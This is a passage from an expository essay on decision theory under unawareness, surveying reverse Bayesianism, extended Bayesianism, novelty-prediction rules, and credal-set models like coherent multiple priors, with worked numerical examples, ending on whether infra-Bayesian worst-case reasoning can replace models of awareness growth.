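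The rule also doesn't determine q. Reverse Bayesianism allows the edge to have a probability of 0.001, or of 0.9, which would leave 0.06 for heads and 0.04 for tails. The value of q doesn't affect how the agent compares bets on heads with bets on tails, but it does affect other choices. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads or tails is worth 90 cents if q is 0.10 and 99 cents if q is 0.01, so whether an agent should buy it for 95 cents depends on q.

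Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory has the same gap, since it doesn't determine the prior. In both cases an observer can infer the missing probabilities from the agent's choices. This is a fair answer for someone describing an agent's behaviour, but it is less helpful to an agent deciding what to believe. That agent has to choose a new number after every discovery, whereas a Bayesian chooses a prior only once.

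### When a discovery favours one of the old possibilities

In 2021 the philosopher Anna Mahtani raised a difficulty with the example of a guest in a shared flat. The guest believes that only Bob, a tenant, and his landlord live there. She hears someone singing in the shower. Suppose she gives each of them a probability of one half, so that "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" are each as probable as "the singer is the landlord". It then occurs to her that there might be another tenant. If she now gives Bob 0.4, the landlord 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, she preserves the proportion between Bob and the landlord, but the probability that the singer is a tenant becomes 0.6, one and a half times that of the landlord. She can preserve both proportions only by giving the other tenant a probability of zero.

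Karni and Vierø's theorem avoids the contradiction because it preserves proportions only between the old states. If the guest's old states were "Bob" and "the landlord", the other tenant is a new state, and she may assign 0.4 to Bob, 0.4 to the landlord and 0.2 to the other tenant. But if her old states were "a tenant" and "the landlord", she has learned that the first state divides into two. The two tenants must then share a probability of 0.5, and the landlord keeps the other 0.5. The theorem is consistent, but the probabilities it allows depend on which description she used. She may never have chosen one, because she had no reason to prefer either when she thought Bob was the only tenant.

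Also in 2021, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. In one of their cases, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, which had not occurred to him. It seems reasonable for him to now lower the probability of an affair relative to that of an innocent friendship.

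Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives a similar example in which the effect is easy to calculate. A card player thinks his opponent is probably irrational, because her moves make no sense under the rules he knows. He then discovers that the game has two variants. Suppose, for illustration, that before the game he gave a probability of 0.1 to her being irrational. An irrational player would make these moves half the time, while a rational one following the rules he knows would make them only 1% of the time. The probability that she is irrational is then

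(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

Suppose he thinks a rational opponent is equally likely to be playing either variant, and that under the other variant she would make these moves half the time. The chance that a rational opponent would make them rises from 1% to 25.5%, and the probability that she is irrational falls to about 18%. The discovery changed his beliefs because it offered a better explanation of the moves he had already seen. He has seen no new ones, and nobody has told him which variant she is playing.

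Reverse Bayesianism would keep the probability at 85% if the player's old states were "rational" and "irrational". This seems unreasonable, since he reached that figure only because he was unaware of the second variant. Awareness consistency is therefore plausible when a discovery has no bearing on which of the old possibilities is more likely, but it should not be required for every discovery.

### Extending beliefs before updating them

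Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, separates the growth in awareness from the evidence that comes with it. The agent first extends its old probabilities to the new distinctions without changing the probability of any old event. It then uses Bayes' rule to update on that evidence.

In Piermont's example, a patient knows of three diseases that could explain his symptoms. He gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C a probability of 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that researchers have found two variants of C, and that his tests exclude the second. The patient had no prior probability for this news because he was unaware of the variants. He can, however, divide the 1/4 for disease C equally between them, exclude the second variant, and rescale the rest:

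| | Before | After extending | After updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C, first variant | 1/4 in total | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C, second variant | | 1/8 | 0 |

The patient didn't have to divide C's probability equally between its two variants. If he had put nearly all of it on the first, A would have stayed close to 1/2, and if he had put nearly all of it on the second, A would have risen to nearly 2/3. But A must remain twice as probable as B, because the news excluded no part of either. Piermont proves that this rule is equivalent to a condition on bets, under which an agent may reverse its preference between two bets only if the event that became less attractive contains a part that the evidence excluded. The patient may therefore lose interest in insurance against C, but his preference between insuring against A and insuring against B can't change.

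Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the agent discovers new distinctions without learning which of them apply. The rule is much less restrictive when a discovery cuts across everything the agent had in mind. Take the investor who has never thought of lawsuits and gives an innovation a probability of 0.5. She becomes aware of lawsuits and learns at the same time that the firm is facing one. If she thinks innovative firms attract most of the lawsuits, she might extend her beliefs as follows:

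| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No innovation | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The probability of an innovation then rises to 0.8, though it would have fallen to 0.2 if the agent had held the opposite view of lawsuits. Extended Bayesianism permits either change, or any other, as long as anything that had probability zero still has it. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts because they change how the agent sees every possibility it had already considered.

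This gives a partial answer to Steele and Stefánsson. We can treat the card player's discovery that the game has a second variant as unforeseen evidence. Because this evidence could be true under either of his old possibilities, extended Bayesianism allows the probability that his opponent is irrational to fall from 85% to 18%, but it would also have allowed a rise to 99%. The 18% came from the assumptions about how each kind of player behaves, not from extended Bayesianism.

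Piermont also shows that if an agent follows the rule at each discovery and never learns anything it had considered impossible, a single probability distribution over the final, most detailed set of states accounts for all its past beliefs. We can recover the agent's belief at any stage by conditioning that distribution on what it knew then and ignoring the distinctions it had not yet discovered. In hindsight the agent looks like an ordinary Bayesian, although it could not have written down that distribution at the start.

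*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) generalizes reverse Bayesianism in another direction. In its example, a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner may fail to foresee a tsunami (a restriction), or may foresee one without considering its direction (a coarsening). A single model covers both kinds of unawareness, for consequences as well as states. Its six axioms imply that the agent always maximizes expected utility and, when awareness changes, preserves the relative probabilities of surviving events. The axioms reduce to Savage's if awareness never changes and, unlike Karni and Vierø's, don't presuppose lotteries with known probabilities.

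Dietrich finds that utilities may have to change as well. The utilities of surviving consequences can be shifted and rescaled, but their relative spacing must stay the same. For example, utilities of 0, 5 and 10 might become 2, 4.5 and 7. The middle consequence is still exactly as good as an even chance of the other two, so the agent's attitude to risk among the old consequences is unchanged. Dietrich's theorem gives reverse Bayesianism a broader foundation, but the objections from the flat and the card game still apply, because his rule for probabilities has the same proportionality.

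Piermont mentions that an agent can avoid adding states from outside by starting with an event that stands for whatever it doesn't yet understand. Each discovery then separates out a part of that event. Chloé de Canson defended a view of this kind in 2024, arguing that ordinary Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth through such catch-all possibilities. On this view, the coin landing on its edge was always part of "something other than heads or tails". Like Holliday's "some other game", this approach suits only an agent that suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete.

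### Agents that expect to be surprised

In Karni and Vierø's first model, the agent treats its list of possibilities as complete after every discovery, however often the list has turned out to be incomplete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence called "none of the above", which stands for any consequences the agent can't yet describe, and there may be many of these or none. If each of two drugs can lead to success, failure or "none of the above", there are nine states. The agent can fully describe four of them, and in the other five at least one drug has an unknown effect.

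The agent assigns a probability to each state and a utility to "none of the above", the unknown consequence. A low utility represents fear of the unknown and a high one represents excitement. To derive this utility from choices, Karni and Vierø need bets that someone could settle. Someone can promise to deliver "whatever new consequence turns up, if one does", but can't promise to deliver an unknown consequence in a state where nothing unknown happens. The model therefore allows an act to yield the unknown consequence only in states where the agent would discover one.

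This can change which drug the patient chooses. Suppose the old drug has been used for so long that the patient is sure it has no unknown effects, while the new one might have some.

| Old drug | New drug | Probability if the patient thinks her list is complete | Probability if she allows for surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | success | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| failure | success | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| success | failure | 0.15 | 0.12 |
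| failure | failure | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| success | something unknown | – | 0.13 |
| failure | something unknown | – | 0.07 |

Let success have a utility of 1 and failure 0. If the patient thinks her list is complete, the old drug has an expected utility of 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 and the new one 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, so she takes the new drug. If she allows for surprises, the old drug's expected utility is still 0.65, but the new one's is 0.60 + 0.20u, where u is her utility for the unknown effect. She then prefers the new drug only if u is above 0.25. If she thinks an unknown effect would be as far below failure as success is above it, u is −1, so the new drug's expected utility is only 0.40 and she takes the old one.

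The relative probabilities of the four fully described states are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from allowing for surprises. In Karni and Vierø's own version, the patient's excitement about the unknown can lead her to take a new drug that she would reject under the first model. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, fear of the unknown leads a sailor to choose the familiar route to India around the Cape of Good Hope over an untried westward route.

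A single utility for the unknown is a strong simplification, since it has to cover discoveries as different as penicillin and syphilis. But it separates an agent's attitude to the unknown from its attitude to known risks, and the two are easy to confuse. Karni and Vierø use this distinction to interpret two experiments. Ma and Schipper tested whether growing awareness changes people's attitudes to known risks and could not reject the hypothesis that it doesn't. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people's risk preferences did change after they had dealt with an environment whose states they knew only imperfectly. Ma and Schipper pointed out that the participants in Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov's experiment probably suspected there were still states they didn't know about. Their choices may therefore have reflected a fear of further surprises.

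After a discovery, the agent has to decide how much remains unknown. The relative probabilities of the states that it could already describe stay the same, as in the first model, but the total probability of the unknown can go up or down. Karni and Vierø suggest that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas finding the structure of DNA raised new questions and made people think they knew less than they had supposed. Suppose an agent gives heads 0.54, tails 0.36 and "none of the above" 0.10, and then discovers that the coin can land on its edge. All of these revisions are permissible:

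| Sense of how much is unknown | Heads | Tails | Edge | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| stays the same | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| shrinks slightly | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| shrinks a lot | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If the probability of the unknown grows or stays the same, the probabilities of heads and tails must fall to make room for the edge. If the probability of the unknown shrinks, those of heads and tails may fall, stay the same or rise. Karni and Vierø add that an agent whose sense of the unknown never shrinks must believe there will always be more consequences to discover. The first model corresponds to an agent that always gives "none of the above" a probability of zero.

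### Predicting novelty from past samples

In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) connects the probability of the unknown with how often the agent has been surprised before, which Karni and Vierø don't do. His agent repeatedly samples objects, as a naturalist does when catching insects one at a time. He draws on statistical work on predicting the discovery of new species.

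The naturalist can't assign a probability to catching a species she has never heard of, but she can consider whether the third insect will belong to the same species as the first. Three catches can form five patterns. All three insects may belong to one species, all may differ, or exactly two may match, which can happen in three ways. Schipper assumes that patterns with the same group sizes are equally probable, so the three ways to get one matching pair have the same probability. This is reasonable if she catches every insect by the same method.

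He also assumes that she rules out no pattern in advance. The probability of catching a known species again depends only on how often she has caught it and on the total number of catches. The probability of a new species depends only on the number of species so far and the total number of catches. If the naturalist has caught T insects belonging to k species, and nⱼ of them belong to species j, her probabilities for the next catch must then have the form

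P(new species) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

P(species j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

The number α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ raises the probability of novelty at the start, while α controls how much past novelties raise the probability of further ones. Suppose she has caught ten insects from four species, five of the first, three of the second and one each of the others. With θ = 1, the formulas give:

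| Next insect | α = 0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a new species | 1/11 | 3/11 |
| the species caught five times | 5/11 | 4.5/11 |
| the species caught three times | 3/11 | 2.5/11 |
| each species caught once | 1/11 | 0.5/11 |

If the eleventh insect belongs to a new species, an agent with α = 0 slightly lowers its probability that the twelfth will too, to 1/12. An agent with α = 0.5 raises that probability from 3/11 to 3.5/12, or from about 27% to 29%. Both agents satisfy reverse Bayesianism. For example, with α = 0.5 the first species remains 1.8 times as probable as the second. Unlike reverse Bayesianism alone, the formulas also determine the probability of the newly discovered species, which is 0.5/12, or about 4%, when α = 0.5.

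Schipper shows that assuming equally probable patterns doesn't guarantee reverse Bayesianism, although the best-known prediction rules that make this assumption satisfy it. He identifies the case with α = 0 and θ = 1 as a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. Karni and Vierø instead give De Morgan's probability of a new species as 1/(T + k + 1), which would be 1/15 in this example rather than 1/11.

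The values of α and θ are matters of opinion, but we can work them out from how the naturalist values two bets. Suppose she has caught one insect of one species and then two of another, and cares only about expected money. If she values a bet that pays $1 if the next insect is a new species at 50 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it belongs to the first species at 12.5 cents, then (2α + θ)/(3 + θ) = 0.5 and (1 − α)/(3 + θ) = 0.125. The only solution is α = 0.5 and θ = 1.

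These formulas let an agent in the coin example give some probability to a result it has never imagined. If the agent has seen 1,000 flips, all of them heads or tails, the probability of something new on the next flip is 1/1,001 with α = 0 and θ = 1, or 2/1,001 with α = 0.5 and θ = 1. Both figures depend on the assumption that the order of past results doesn't matter. Schipper hopes that such rules can also help predict new technologies, including dangerous ones, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of human invention to drawing balls from an urn. The assumption about order is harder to defend for inventions, because many of them change how people search for the next one.

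## How unawareness can produce a set of probabilities

The agents in the last section kept a single probability for each event they could describe. *Ambiguity and Awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2020) starts from the idea that unawareness of one possibility can leave an agent without exact probabilities for those she does have in mind. An investor who has never thought of lawsuits may be unable to settle on a probability for an innovation, because that probability depends on whether there is a lawsuit. In the paper's coherent multiple priors model, she holds a credal set, the same object that represents ambiguity about the urn. The model is the strongest formal support for the idea that unawareness and ambiguity can be treated alike.

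### One prior with some of its questions hidden

The model describes the world by a finite list of propositions, each of which is true or false. A state settles all of them, so N propositions give 2ᴺ states. A fully aware agent has one probability distribution π* over these states and maximizes expected utility. An agent that is aware of only a set A of the propositions distinguishes fewer states. Each way u in which the other propositions could turn out gives a conditional distribution over the states this agent can distinguish, and its credal set is the convex hull of these distributions, which consists of the distributions themselves and all their mixtures:

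Π(A) = convex hull of { π*( · | u) : u settles every proposition outside A }

Suppose a fully aware investor would assign these probabilities:

| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| No innovation | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The probability of an innovation is 0.3/0.4 = 3/4 if there is a lawsuit and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 if there isn't. An investor who is unaware of lawsuits distinguishes only two states, innovation and no innovation, and her credal set contains every probability of an innovation from 1/3 to 3/4. Under the maximin rule, a ticket that pays a dollar if there is an innovation is worth 33 cents to her, and a ticket that pays a dollar if there isn't is worth 25 cents.

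If she then thinks of lawsuits, her two states become four, and the single distribution in the table replaces her credal set. The probability of an innovation is now exactly 0.5, and each ticket is worth 50 cents. She has learned nothing new about the firm, so the prices are higher only because she thought of lawsuits.

### Why the agent holds a range

The investor could have held the probability 0.5 all along. The agents in Karni and Vierø's model and in Dietrich's would do so, because they keep a state's total probability unchanged when a discovery splits that state. Grant and colleagues defend the range with an example about evidence. A policy maker must choose between a cheap hygiene campaign and an expensive quarantine in response to an epidemic. The campaign is worth 1 if it contains the disease, a successful quarantine is worth 1/2, and an uncontrolled epidemic is worth 0. The quarantine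 works with probability 4/5, so its expected value is 0.4.

The policy maker knows that the campaign's success depends on how well people comply. It also depends on household size, which she has never considered:

| | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
| Success if compliance is high | 1 | 1/2 |
| Success if compliance is low | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability of high compliance | 3/11 | 9/13 |
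| Overall probability of success | 7/11 (64%) | 9/26 (35%) |

She has results from trials in other countries, and they differ by more than chance can explain, even between countries with similar compliance. She could average them, but her country is of one particular kind, and the average may not fit any country. She could weight each trial by how closely that country resembles hers, as Savage's theory would require in some form. But she doesn't know which resemblances matter, so the weights would be guesses that she couldn't justify to the public or to a colleague who guessed differently. Grant and colleagues therefore let her keep the whole range from 35% to 64%.

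Under the maximin rule, the campaign is worth 0.35, and she chooses the quarantine. A fully aware policy maker who gives small households a probability of 11/24 would put the campaign's chance of success at 23/48, or about 48%, and choose the campaign. Grant and colleagues interpret the unaware choice as an instance of the precautionary principle.

This policy maker knows that some factor is missing, although she can't name it. In a preprint of the paper, Grant and colleagues call her "cognizant" rather than "aware" of such factors because, on plausible definitions, being aware that there are propositions one is unaware of is a contradiction. Another policy maker who pooled representative data from all the countries and never noticed the differences would be just as unaware of household size, but would report a single figure of 48%. Unawareness therefore produces a range only if the evidence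 happens to be divided along the hidden factor and the agent takes the disagreement seriously.

### The unanimity axiom

Grant and colleagues take most of the model's axioms about preferences from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004). The agent can rank any two acts it can describe, and its rankings are transitive and continuous. It ranks one act at least as high as another if the first is at least as good in every state, and it isn't indifferent between all acts. When acts are mixed with a third act, an unaware agent's rankings follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom, while a fully aware agent's follow Savage's stricter requirement. Unawareness is therefore the only source of departures from expected utility in the model.

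An unaware agent's ranking of two acts may change when we mix both with a third act that hedges one of them. If no such mixture reverses the ranking, the agent unambiguously prefers the higher-ranked act. The 2004 work proved that, for every agent that satisfies these axioms, a unique closed convex set of distributions represents this unambiguous preference. One act is unambiguously at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set.

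Grant and colleagues' unanimity axiom is the first to connect this set to what the agent is unaware of. Under this axiom, an unaware agent finds one act unambiguously at least as good as another if and only if a fully aware agent would rank the first act at least as high for every way the missing propositions could turn out.

The "if" part resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. The ticket on an innovation is worth more than 30 cents whether or not there is a lawsuit, so an investor unaware of lawsuits should unambiguously prefer it to 30 cents. An investor who simply held the probability 0.5 would also satisfy this requirement. Under the "only if" part, no unaware investor may unambiguously prefer the ticket to a sure 40 cents, because it is worth 75 cents if there is a lawsuit but only 33 cents if there isn't. This rules out the investor with a probability of 0.5, who would unambiguously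 prefer the ticket.

The "if" part keeps the investor's probabilities between 1/3 and 3/4, and the "only if" part makes them fill that whole interval. Grant and colleagues defend the "only if" part by arguing that representative and accurate evidence would reveal a reversal even to someone who didn't know its cause. This is plausible for a policy maker with trials from many countries, but much less so for an investor considering a single firm. Without the "only if" part, the model doesn't turn unawareness into ambiguity.

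The axioms determine the credal set but not how the agent uses it to make decisions. They do not include Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion, and they require only that the ticket on an innovation be worth between 33 and 75 cents. An investor who gives equal weight to the lowest and highest expected values would price the ticket at 54 cents, more than it is worth to a fully aware investor. A policy maker who used the same weights would value the campaign at 0.49 and choose it over the quarantine. Grant and colleagues say they are agnostic about the decision rule, so the maximin rule in their epidemic example is an additional assumption.

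### Separate rules for information and awareness

The agent in the model receives information and becomes aware of new propositions at different times, and it follows a different rule in each case. Information must concern propositions the agent already has in mind, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set when it receives some. For example, if the policy maker learns that compliance is high, her range of probabilities that the campaign will succeed changes from 35–64% to 50–100%.

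When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, it replaces distributions that differ only in that proposition with a weighted average of them. Suppose the policy maker learns that compliance is high and then thinks of household size. High compliance is more common with large households, so the probability of small households is now 1/4 instead of 11/24. The campaign's chance of success is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. She would have reached the same figure by thinking of household size first and then learning about compliance. Grant and colleagues call the model coherent because the order does not change the result.

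If several propositions are missing, each discovery removes part of the ambiguity. Suppose the investor is unaware of both lawsuits and rival firms, and a fully aware investor would assign these probabilities:

| Hidden circumstances | Probability | Probability of an innovation |
|---|---|---|
| lawsuit and rival | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| lawsuit, no rival | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| rival, no lawsuit | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0.3 |

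At first the investor's probability of an innovation ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. If she discovers rivals, she averages the rows that differ only in whether there is a rival, and the probability then ranges from 1/3 to 3/4, as in the first example. If she discovers lawsuits instead, it ranges from 0.4 to 0.65. Once she has discovered both, in either order, the probability is 0.5. Each discovery doubles the number of states and halves the number of conditional distributions that generate the credal set.

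Averaging never produces a probability outside the old range. A discovery that brings no information can therefore raise the maximin value of a bet the agent could already describe, but can't lower it. By contrast, the discovery that a coin can land on its edge lowered the value of the earlier tickets on heads and tails.

The rule for information can violate dynamic consistency. Suppose the policy maker chooses between two contracts, both of which pay nothing if compliance is low. If compliance is high, contract A pays $100 if the campaign succeeds, and contract B pays $60 whatever happens. The expected payments are:

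| | Small households | Large households | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before she learns about compliance | $27.27 | $34.62 | $27.27 |
| B, before she learns about compliance | $16.36 | $41.54 | $16.36 |
| A, after she learns that compliance is high | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| B, after she learns that compliance is high | $60 | $60 | $60 |

A maximin policy maker chooses contract A in advance but wants to exchange it for B as soon as she learns that compliance is high, the only case in which either contract pays. Before the news, the worst case for both contracts was small households, because high compliance was unlikely if households were small. Updating each probability distribution separately ignores how likely each one made high compliance, whereas the infra-Bayesian update takes this into account and would lead her to keep A.

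In a 2019 draft, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin explain why they accept this. A theory with sets of priors can't satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism unless it restricts the preferences it allows. Consequentialism is the principle that payoffs in branches already ruled out shouldn't affect a choice. The three authors keep consequentialism and require dynamic consistency only for unambiguous preferences. The policy maker's preference for A was never unambiguous, since B was better with large households, so her change of mind doesn't violate their axioms.

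### Limits of the derivation

The investor and the policy maker both fail to distinguish between some states. Grant and colleagues model only this kind of unawareness, called coarsening. They set aside restriction, in which the agent leaves out some states entirely, as a different problem that can lead to surprise. Applying their formula to restriction doesn't produce ambiguity. Suppose a fully aware agent gives heads a probability of 0.54, tails 0.36 and the edge 0.10, while an unaware agent has only the states heads and tails. If the coin doesn't land on its edge, the conditional probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If it does land on its edge, neither of the unaware agent's states is true, so there is no conditional distribution over them. The unaware agent is left with one distribution and no ambiguity, even though it is missing a possibility that occurs with probability 0.10.

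We can turn this into a coarsening by replacing "tails" with "not heads". The probability of heads is then 0 if the coin lands on its edge and 0.6 if it doesn't, so the agent's probability of heads ranges from 0 to 0.6 and a ticket on heads has a maximin value of zero. The value would still be zero if the coin had a one in a million chance of landing on its edge, because the credal set includes the conditional distribution for every hidden circumstance that has positive probability.

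For the same reason, the range tends to grow with the number of missing propositions. If they include nearly everything that determines whether a firm innovates, innovation is almost certain under some combinations of them and almost impossible under others. The investor's range then runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which is no more informative than the infra-Bayesian hypothesis that allows every distribution. The ranges in the examples are narrower because the examples have only one or two hidden factors, which leave much of the outcome to chance.

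A more basic difficulty is that the agent can't calculate its credal set. The bounds of 1/3 and 3/4 come from a distribution over lawsuits, which the investor has never thought of. The policy maker avoids this problem only because some trials took place in countries with small households and others in countries with large ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that most real countries would have a mixture. If the share of small households in the countries with trials varied only from 30% to 70%, and success rates varied in proportion, she would see results between 43% and 55%. Even a maximin policy maker would then choose the campaign over the quarantine. The apparently cautious choice of quarantine therefore depends on having trials from countries near the extremes.

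Grant and colleagues compare the hidden propositions to latent variables in statistics, which influence the data but have not been measured. Fitting one model for each value of such a variable gives a range of predictions, and assigning probabilities to the values reduces the range to a single prediction. But a statistician who fits those models already suspects that the variable exists. Grant and colleagues also point out that coherence is testable in principle. Once an agent is fully aware, we can ask for its probabilities and work out what it should have believed before, although by then it no longer needs the range.

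The model also leaves out many of the acts for which unawareness matters most. An unaware agent can consider only acts whose payoffs depend on propositions it has in mind. The investor can bet on an innovation, but she can't correctly describe the act of buying the firm, because the profit depends on whether there is a lawsuit.

### Acts with more than one possible consequence

Earlier theories dealt with this problem by letting an act have several possible consequences in one state. Ghirardato (1995), in *Coping With Ignorance*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2001, models a decision maker who knows that her picture of the world is too coarse. She assigns ordinary probabilities to the contingencies she can describe, but an act may yield any of a set of consequences in each of them. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, give Ghirardato's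 formula for the value of an act f, where p(ω) is the probability of contingency ω and u is utility. For finitely many contingencies it is

V(f) = sum over ω of p(ω) × min { u(x) : x in f(ω) }

Suppose the investor gives an innovation a probability of 0.5. Buying the firm would earn her $100,000 with an innovation and $40,000 without one, and a lawsuit would cost $100,000. She has never thought of lawsuits, but she knows from experience that such purchases sometimes turn out much worse than they should:

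| | Probability | Possible profits from buying |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.5 | $0 or $100,000 |
| No innovation | 0.5 | −$60,000 or $40,000 |

If she cares only about expected money, the purchase is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−60,000) = −$30,000 under the formula, so she declines. A fully aware investor with the joint probabilities from the first example would value it at +$30,000 and buy.

We can also express the investor's caution as a belief function, which measures how much probability definitely supports an event. An innovation guarantees that she won't lose money, so her belief that she won't lose money is 0.5. No contingency guarantees that she will lose money, so her belief that she will is 0. These beliefs add up to only 0.5, whereas the probabilities of two opposite events would add up to 1. The remaining 0.5 is the probability of "no innovation", which is compatible with both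 events.

A credal set leads to the same caution. The set contains every distribution over the four detailed states, with and without a lawsuit, that gives an innovation a total probability of 0.5. The worst distribution puts all the probability on lawsuits, which gives the purchase an expected value of −$30,000. Ghirardato's rule is therefore equivalent to the maximin rule with complete ignorance about how each contingency's probability is divided among its detailed states. Taking the minimum reflects pessimism. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2022), who also study acts with sets of consequences, obtain belief functions from systematic pessimism and plausibility functions, the corresponding upper bounds, from systematic optimism.

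Ghirardato's theory gives an innovation an exact probability but leaves its consequences uncertain, and the coherent multiple priors model does the reverse. Grant and colleagues object that theories like Ghirardato's assume complete ignorance, and they base their own range of probabilities on how the hidden factors actually affect the known ones. But Ghirardato's decision maker doesn't need a hidden prior. She only has to know which consequences are possible, even if she can't say what would cause them. Ghirardato also studies how the decision maker's beliefs change as unforeseen events become foreseen, and argues that she will come to resemble Savage's agent as her picture of the world becomes finer, provided that the picture is faithful.

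Sujoy Mukerji published a similar theory in 1997. It also starts with probabilities for the contingencies the agent has in mind and links each contingency to a set of complete states. Mukerji showed that an agent that expects its view of the future to be incomplete may behave as if it distorted probabilities. Epstein and colleagues say this theory differs from Ghirardato's only in detail. They criticize both theories for taking the agent's coarse contingencies as given even though nobody can observe them.

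They try to infer the contingencies from choices between menus, which are sets of options from which the agent will choose later. Suppose a traveller can pack boots, sandals or both. In some circumstances that she can't describe, only boots would be useful, and in others only sandals would be. A useful pair is worth 1 and a useless one 0. Epstein and colleagues have one model for a traveller who expects to know everything relevant before she chooses from what she has packed:

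W₁(menu) = min over π in Π of E_π[ value of the best option on the menu ]

If the probability that boots will be useful ranges from 1/3 to 3/4, packing only boots is worth 1/3, packing only sandals is worth 1/4 and packing both is worth 1. If she could take only one pair and chose it by tossing a coin after the circumstances were settled, the plan would be worth 1/2. Epstein and colleagues compare such an agent to someone playing against a malevolent nature, which resembles Murphy in infra-Bayesianism. Nature can fill in the details so that either boots or sandals are useless, but not both. Tossing the coin in advance wouldn't help, because nature could respond to the result.

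In their other model the traveller expects her understanding to be still coarse when she makes her final choice. She will learn only that her tastes belong to some set U, and she assigns a probability μ to each such set:

W₂(menu) = E_μ[ max over options of the min over tastes in U of the option's value ]

If U includes both the taste for boots and the taste for sandals, packing both pairs is worth 0, because either pair might be the useless one. Tossing a coin between them raises the value to 1/2. Preferring to randomize at this late stage is therefore evidence that someone expects details to remain missing, and an observer could detect it without knowing the details.

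This improves on assuming a list of contingencies, but the formulas still list the tastes the traveller might turn out to have. Epstein and colleagues accept that she foresees the tastes within each set U and lacks only their probabilities. If it snows so heavily that both pairs are useless, she has a taste that her calculation leaves out, and packing both pairs is worth 0 instead of the 1 it was worth in the first model.

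## Whether worst-case reasoning can replace a model of awareness growth

The traveller can't list every taste she might turn out to have, but a robot's designer can define the full set of signals the robot might receive, because its sensors can send only a limited number. If its camera takes pictures of 100 black-and-white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and some of them show a coin standing on its edge. A history is a sequence of such pictures and the robot's motor commands, so a state space made of histories contains every experience the robot could have. The agent that bet on coin flips lacked a state for the edge only because its designer had reduced its observations to "heads" and "tails".

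### The claim at its strongest

Infra-Bayesianism may not need a theory of awareness growth. If an agent has fixed sensors and motors, its state space already contains every possible history of its actions and observations. A surprise is a history with a pattern that none of the agent's hypotheses singled out, and an imprecise hypothesis allows for such patterns by not ruling them out. The agent then needs only a large enough credal set and the maximin rule, not new states or a rule for moving probability onto them. Nobody seems to have defended this claim in print, so the claim and the tests below are reconstructions from the definitions of the two theories.

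AXRP introduced its 2021 interview with Kosoy as a discussion of environments whose exact form "might be outside the range of possibilities we can possibly consider". The range here is the hypothesis class, not the state space, so the remark does not describe unawareness, although it sounds similar. The closest view in philosophy is de Canson's, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, that awareness growth is refinement, an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart. This view suits histories well, since any new concept that applies to them sorts the same histories more finely. But de Canson uses it to defend ordinary Bayesianism, without sets of probabilities or worst cases.

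There are good reasons to prefer sets of probabilities to a single one here. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that a Bayesian may have a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits of a sequence and still fail to learn them, because its prior doesn't cover how the odd-numbered bits behave. An imprecise hypothesis about the even bits doesn't have this problem. Gordon Belot had described problems that no rational method of forming beliefs is likely to get right, although a Bayesian must be certain in advance that she will. Weatherson (2015) argues that this immodesty counts against precise probabilities, but that the objection doesn't carry over neatly to imprecise ones.

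Credal sets also weaken an old objection from the economist George Shackle, which *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) retells. The objection is that if an agent spreads its probability over five hypotheses and then thinks of a sixth, it has to lower its probabilities for the first five. Suppose it gave each of the five a probability of 0.2. With a credal set, it could have left between 0 and 0.1 for "something else" from the start, so that each of the five had a probability between 0.18 and 0.2. If the sixth hypothesis should then get 0.05, the others fall to 0.19 each, which the set already allowed.

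### A finer distinction

The investor who has never thought of lawsuits is the strongest example for the claim that worst-case reasoning can replace a model of awareness growth. Under the maximin rule, she values the ticket that pays a dollar if there is an innovation at 33 cents. The ticket is worth at least that much with or without a lawsuit, so the credal set protects her against lawsuits even though she has never thought of them.

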